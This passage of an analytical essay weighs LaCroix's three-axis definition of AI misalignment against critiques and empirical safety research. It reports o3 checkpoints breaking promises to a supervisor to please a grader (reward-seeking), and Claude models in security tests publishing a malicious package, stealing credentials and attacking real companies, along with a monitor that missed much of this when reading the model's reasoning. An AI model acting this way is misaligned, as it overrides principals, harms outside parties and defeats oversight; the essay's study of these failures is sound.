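The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. They can't show the effect of years of coverage. They also use a rating scale, which lets people be very worried about everything, whereas a funder who gives more to one cause has less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* raises much the same reservation, noting that funding, expertise and regulatory attention remain open questions. Gilardi told the University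 of Zurich, where both researchers work, that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Stories about extinction may also hold people's attention less than the critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when messages dealt with nearby harms such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. They argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to produce sustained public engagement. If so, people who fear catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

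### What the co-authorship data can show

Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship offers indirect evidence on the institutional side of the question. Their dataset contained 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that combined the two. On these figures, safety research has not displaced ethics research. But the balance depends partly on the choice of conferences, which included two devoted to ethics and society. Before filtering, those two supplied 1,473 papers, compared with 130 from a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Paper counts also do not measure how much money each field received.

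The study's evidence of separation is firmer. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of safety and ethics researchers they could connect through a chain of at most five co-authorships. They could connect 16.9 percent, a real but moderate gap from the 21.5 percent they could connect when they randomly assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels in the same network.

They also argue that the connection between the fields is unusually fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure is still 52.9 percent with random labels. Removing the 50 best-connected authors cuts it to about 13 percent in the real data and 14 percent with random labels. Most of the fragility therefore seems to come from the concentration of co-authorship across the whole network, and has little to do with the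 boundary between safety and ethics.

### Other ways to link the two concerns

Several writers argue that present AI harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems could worsen other existential risks through their social and political effects, even if no one builds a misaligned AGI. In *Two types of AI existential risk*, Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe caused by a very advanced system from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. Vold, who spoke alongside LaCroix and Kasirzadeh at their 2023 symposium on value alignment, takes a similarly broad view in her work with Harris, which considers AI arms races and weapons as well as loss of control.

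If surveillance or disinformation made extinction more likely, a funder who cared only about extinction would have a reason to pay for work on those problems. But the causal link might be weak or absent, and the 2022 paper is presented as a first step that needs estimates of how likely each route is. LaCroix links the problems by classification, so evidence about causes can't undermine his link, but it also gives nobody a reason to move money from one problem to the other.

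Roytburg and Miller propose a more practical connection through shared methods. Safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internals could help ethics researchers audit it for bias, and ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in design could help determine which human values a supervised system should serve. They also suggest tests that would require a model both to treat different groups fairly and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its restrictions. In LaCroix's terms, an auditor who can't see how a model reaches its decisions has the same information problem whether she is looking for racial bias or a hidden goal.

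## Does a shared structure make them the same problem?

LaCroix's definition may be useful in a limited way, provided that biased software and a superintelligence with the wrong goal really do belong in one class. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a cold and rabies are both viral infections can conclude that antibiotics won't cure either, but not which patient to see first.

### Where delegation stops

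Nyrup accepts the objectives axis without reservation, but his doubts begin with the information axis. He finds talk of delegated tasks and poor proxies clearer than talk of "aligning values", and thinks it applies equally well to existing and future technology.

Nyrup agrees that delegation often goes wrong because a person can't know enough about whoever is doing the task. But in the economic models, the agent usually knows more than the principal about its conduct and abilities. The roofer knows that he skimped on the layers under the tiles. An AI system may have no information about its own behaviour, or may be unable to use it as a person would. Nyrup therefore thinks that relying on the economists' categories risks needless anthropomorphism. This charge is awkward for LaCroix because he criticises anthropomorphic language in other people's work.

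LaCroix can answer most of this objection from his own text. He defines an information asymmetry as the principal lacking enough knowledge "to assess, verify, or predict the agent's behaviour", so the system needn't know anything. He also applies the idea to gaps between people, such as a developer who can inspect a model and a resident who can't. But the economics is then less useful. When a roofer takes advantage of the fact that his work is hidden, economists' remedy is to change what he gets paid for. If an opaque model isn't taking advantage of anything, the problem is the more familiar one of a machine that nobody fully understands.

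Nyrup also thinks LaCroix applies the principals axis too broadly. He accepts it for privacy on online platforms, where users and owners delegate tasks to the same system, which serves them very unequally. But LaCroix also uses it for environmental damage and copyright infringement. Nyrup imagines a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, and who never used any technology made from them. Her death is a grave injustice, but he doubts that delegation explains it, since a core part of the wrong is that she was not involved in the delegation.

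LaCroix's 2026 paper contains the beginnings of a response to the review, though it wasn't written as one, since both came out in the same month. He counts people as stakeholders even if a system's creation affects them only indirectly, and he is most concerned about those who aren't also shareholders. On this view, the child's exclusion is a reason to put her case on the principals axis.

That works better for the residents of an over-policed neighbourhood than for the child. The policing program harms residents by doing the task the police delegated to it. The child would still have died if the chips had gone into a games console, or into an AI system with a perfect objective that anyone could inspect. Building fewer AI systems might have saved her, but so might building fewer consoles. It makes more sense to count a harm as misalignment only when it results from what a system does with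 its task. LaCroix doesn't draw the line there, and doing so would remove some of the material on labour and the environment from his account. The link between biased software and catastrophic risk would remain, because both involve harm from what the system does.

Nyrup would go further, reserving "the value alignment problem" for the objectives axis and treating it as one part of a broader class of delegation problems. LaCroix's paper contains a possible objection, although he directs it at people who divide alignment into technical and normative parts. He argues that both parts concern objectives, so anyone who attends only to them will expect the right values to be enough for alignment and will overlook failures that come from secrecy or unequal power. Nyrup could accept this argument and still want a different name for those failures.

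A better objection, which LaCroix doesn't make, is that Nyrup's proposal would exclude inner alignment if we follow LaCroix in putting it on the information axis. Safety researchers regard inner alignment as central to alignment. Still, the narrower definition would cover both a policing program trained on arrest records and a superintelligence pursuing a bad proxy, so his reviewer accepts the part of LaCroix's account that does most to connect AI ethics with AI safety.

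### What a shared definition can't rank

A city can stop using biased policing software and compensate the people it harmed, but nobody could do the same after human extinction. The remedies also differ, since public consultation might improve a policing program's objective but wouldn't restrain a system that had already escaped human control.

LaCroix's axes don't measure these differences. They describe how far a system departs from what people want, but the harm also depends on how much the system can do. A badly misaligned spam filter might lose a few emails, while a slight flaw in the objective of a system running a power grid could kill people. The scaling hypothesis doesn't account for the severity of harm either, because it predicts only that alignment will get harder.

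LaCroix could fairly reply that he never offered a ranking. He describes his contribution as mainly "conceptual infrastructure", and he wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. The question about cost allows severity to be considered. But if his definition doesn't provide a ranking, it can't establish whether extinction or present harms should come first. His view that present harms are more urgent has to rest on something else, such as a judgement that superintelligence is unlikely.

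Economists have studied how much principals lose to their agents, so the theory LaCroix borrowed might supply a measure of severity. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses that theory to dispute the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's warning of catastrophe through a gradual loss of control. In Christiano's scenario, machine learning gets better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints. Systems that seek influence spread, and eventually people can no longer correct them.

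Hanson accepts that agents can earn extra, which economists call "agency rents", when nobody can see everything they know and do. But he expects rents and other losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If an agent does work worth 100 and the principal loses 10 of it, the principal keeps 90. A more capable agent might do work worth 200 and lose the principal 20, leaving 180. For Christiano to be right, the losses would have to outgrow the gains until people were worse off than if they had never used the agent.

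Hanson knows of nothing in the literature that supports this. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them still tend to be modest. He compares humanity to a twelve-year-old monarch, who isn't obviously worse off choosing clever advisers. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to provide the argument.

However, the models find modest losses partly because of their assumptions. Most assume that the principal knows every action the agent might take. A model of a homeowner hiring a roofer would include the risk of cheap tiles but not the possibility that the roofer could get paid by burning the house down. Predictions of AI catastrophe often involve actions that nobody anticipated. Most models also assume that the principal is at least as rational as the agent and that a court will enforce the contract. Laws and rival courtiers may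 protect Hanson's monarch, but they would not restrain a system that could overpower the state.

Agency rents also measure only what the agent gains during the job. An agent could do its work well, save what it earned and later use its savings against the principal, and the models wouldn't include the damage.

Because of these limits, agency theory provides little evidence against catastrophe, but the limits aren't evidence for it. Hanson is right that the case for catastrophe has to come from somewhere else. The limits don't affect LaCroix's definition, because he uses the structure of the economic theory and not its estimates of loss. But they do mean that nobody can work out how dangerous a superintelligence would be by classifying it as an agent with a human principal.

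### Do AI systems have only the values people program?

LaCroix's account assumes that an AI system, unlike a roofer, "has no inherent values" and only the objective that people have programmed.

Some researchers think this is wrong about language models. In a 2023 experiment summarised in a comment below Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson found that shopping agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. They argue that some conflict between agent and principal is inherent, and that more training can't remove it, because a model has tendencies from its earlier training and serves many people with different values.

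*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to predict what the grader will reward and do that, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model will behave the same way, so no one can distinguish them by their scores.

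The researchers therefore changed what the models had learned about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that preferred finishing the task. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or finish the job. A model that followed its developers would break the promise more often when the leadership preferred finishing, and a reward-seeker would break it more often when the grader rewarded finishing.

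They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, so the gap due to the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers saw a similar average trend in trivial matters of coding style across 14 sets of tests, though its strength varied. The findings apply only to the kinds of task they tested, and versions of o3 without safety training may behave differently from the model OpenAI released.

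LaCroix could point out that this tendency isn't inherent, because it came from training that people designed. That is true, but the roofer's values also came from somewhere, and LaCroix himself has compared aligning machines with bringing up children. When someone delegates a task, what matters is whether the agent brings a tendency to it that nobody asked for, as the late version of o3 did.

This tendency is hard to place on LaCroix's axes. If the grader sometimes rewarded the wrong thing, the objective was a poor proxy and the failure belongs on the objectives axis. But a reward-seeker would also get full marks from a flawless grader, so a better objective wouldn't necessarily remove the tendency. The information axis helps explain why nobody notices the tendency, but not the tendency itself, which would still exist after somebody discovered it.

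A small fix would be to let the objectives axis cover what a system has learned to pursue as well as the objective its developers wrote down. Nyrup already describes the axis in terms of proxies generally, and notes that LaCroix's official definition mentions only the objective function even though the book discusses other proxies. LaCroix also treats training data as a proxy for real-world conditions, so he could describe reward-seeking as a result of training that represented those conditions badly.

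The repair weakens one of LaCroix's reasons for recommending his definition, which is that it avoids imprecise claims about AI systems "pursuing goals". But Højmark and colleagues show that such a claim can be reasonably precise. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing what it has learned about the grader changes what it does.

The repaired axis would also cover what existential-risk writers fear. A model might please its grader as an end in itself, or only to stop its developers from modifying it. The experiment can't distinguish between these motives. A model with the second motive would have no reason to keep behaving well once its developers could no longer modify it.

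### When security tests reached real companies

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

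In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. It then used credentials from one of the computers that installed the package to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

Anthropic said in July that these were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet they had reached was simulated. It changed its mind in September, after researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had shown "biased reasoning", meaning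 they interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions.

LaCroix's paper on the three axes appeared a month before Anthropic disclosed these incidents, so applying the axes to them extends his framework and isn't his own analysis. On the objectives axis, the task was to retrieve the data, and the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. On the information axis, the testers didn't know about the open connection, while the model received plenty of evidence of it. This resembles the ordinary economic case more closely than Nyrup's criticism suggests, since the agent had access to important information that the principal lacked. It is harder to say whether the model "knew" about the connection, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

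The information axis also needs care because more information can make oversight worse. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and about 50 percent when researchers removed that reasoning.

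On the principals axis, the organisations that the models attacked were stakeholders who had no say in the tests. Unlike the child in the mine, they were harmed by how an AI system carried out its task. The axis also applies to a choice Anthropic made during training between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one had been trained on tasks that rewarded respecting boundaries, including tasks where the right response was to give up. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released that one because it expected users to agree. Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. LaCroix's framework covers whose convenience Anthropic was considering and who bore the risk, which a purely technical account of the training error could leave out.

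Biased reasoning raises the same difficulty as reward-seeking, because it too is a learned tendency that nobody wrote into an objective. Anthropic found no single root cause. It suspects that reward hacking during training explains much of the difference between models in related tests. A model with more of the boundary training showed less biased reasoning.

There have been other such incidents, and not all of them were caused by a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an evaluation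 organisation, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### Present harm or future risk?

The incidents support LaCroix's claim that alignment is already a problem in existing systems. They also make it harder to dismiss safety researchers' concerns as speculation about fictional machines. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to set up an email account for its task, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. This is a small example of what instrumental convergence predicts, that a system will seek resources because they would help with an unrelated goal.

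The incidents were also far from a bid for power, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably fix these particular failures, but it still calls the incidents "warning shots" because similar failures in more capable systems could do much more harm and its pre-release testing missed the problem.

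In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) makes a more ambitious argument from present to future. He described how about a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If companies automate AI research, he told senators, they will have groups of agents hundreds of times larger, and people will depend on AI systems to explain what is happening. This forecast goes well beyond what a shared structure could establish. It depends on how fast capabilities grow and whether better training and monitoring keep up, and evidence from today's systems bears on both. Present and future risk therefore differ partly in degree, which fits a definition that sets no limit on capability.

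The incidents also test the claim by LaCroix and colleagues that "agentic" AI is largely a new label for an old kind of loop. They accept that "agent" has a legitimate technical history, and their claim may well be right as a description of the mechanism. Mythos 5 alternated between generating text and using software tools, and one can describe everything it did in those terms.

But the loop doesn't explain why some models attack and others don't. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran nine models in it. Eight never attacked, including the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.8. The ninth, a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to exploit flaws in its tasks, attacked in 38 percent of runs. The two versions of Opus 4.8 differed in their training, so calling the system a loop leaves out what made it dangerous.

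LaCroix and colleagues make a stronger point about responsibility when they warn that describing a system as an agent rather than a tool makes its failures easier to excuse. "Recklessness" is a word for people, and applying it to a model could divert attention from those who left the connection open and those who chose the more convenient version of the model. Anthropic names both failures in its assessment, but the companies whose systems Claude entered had no part in either.
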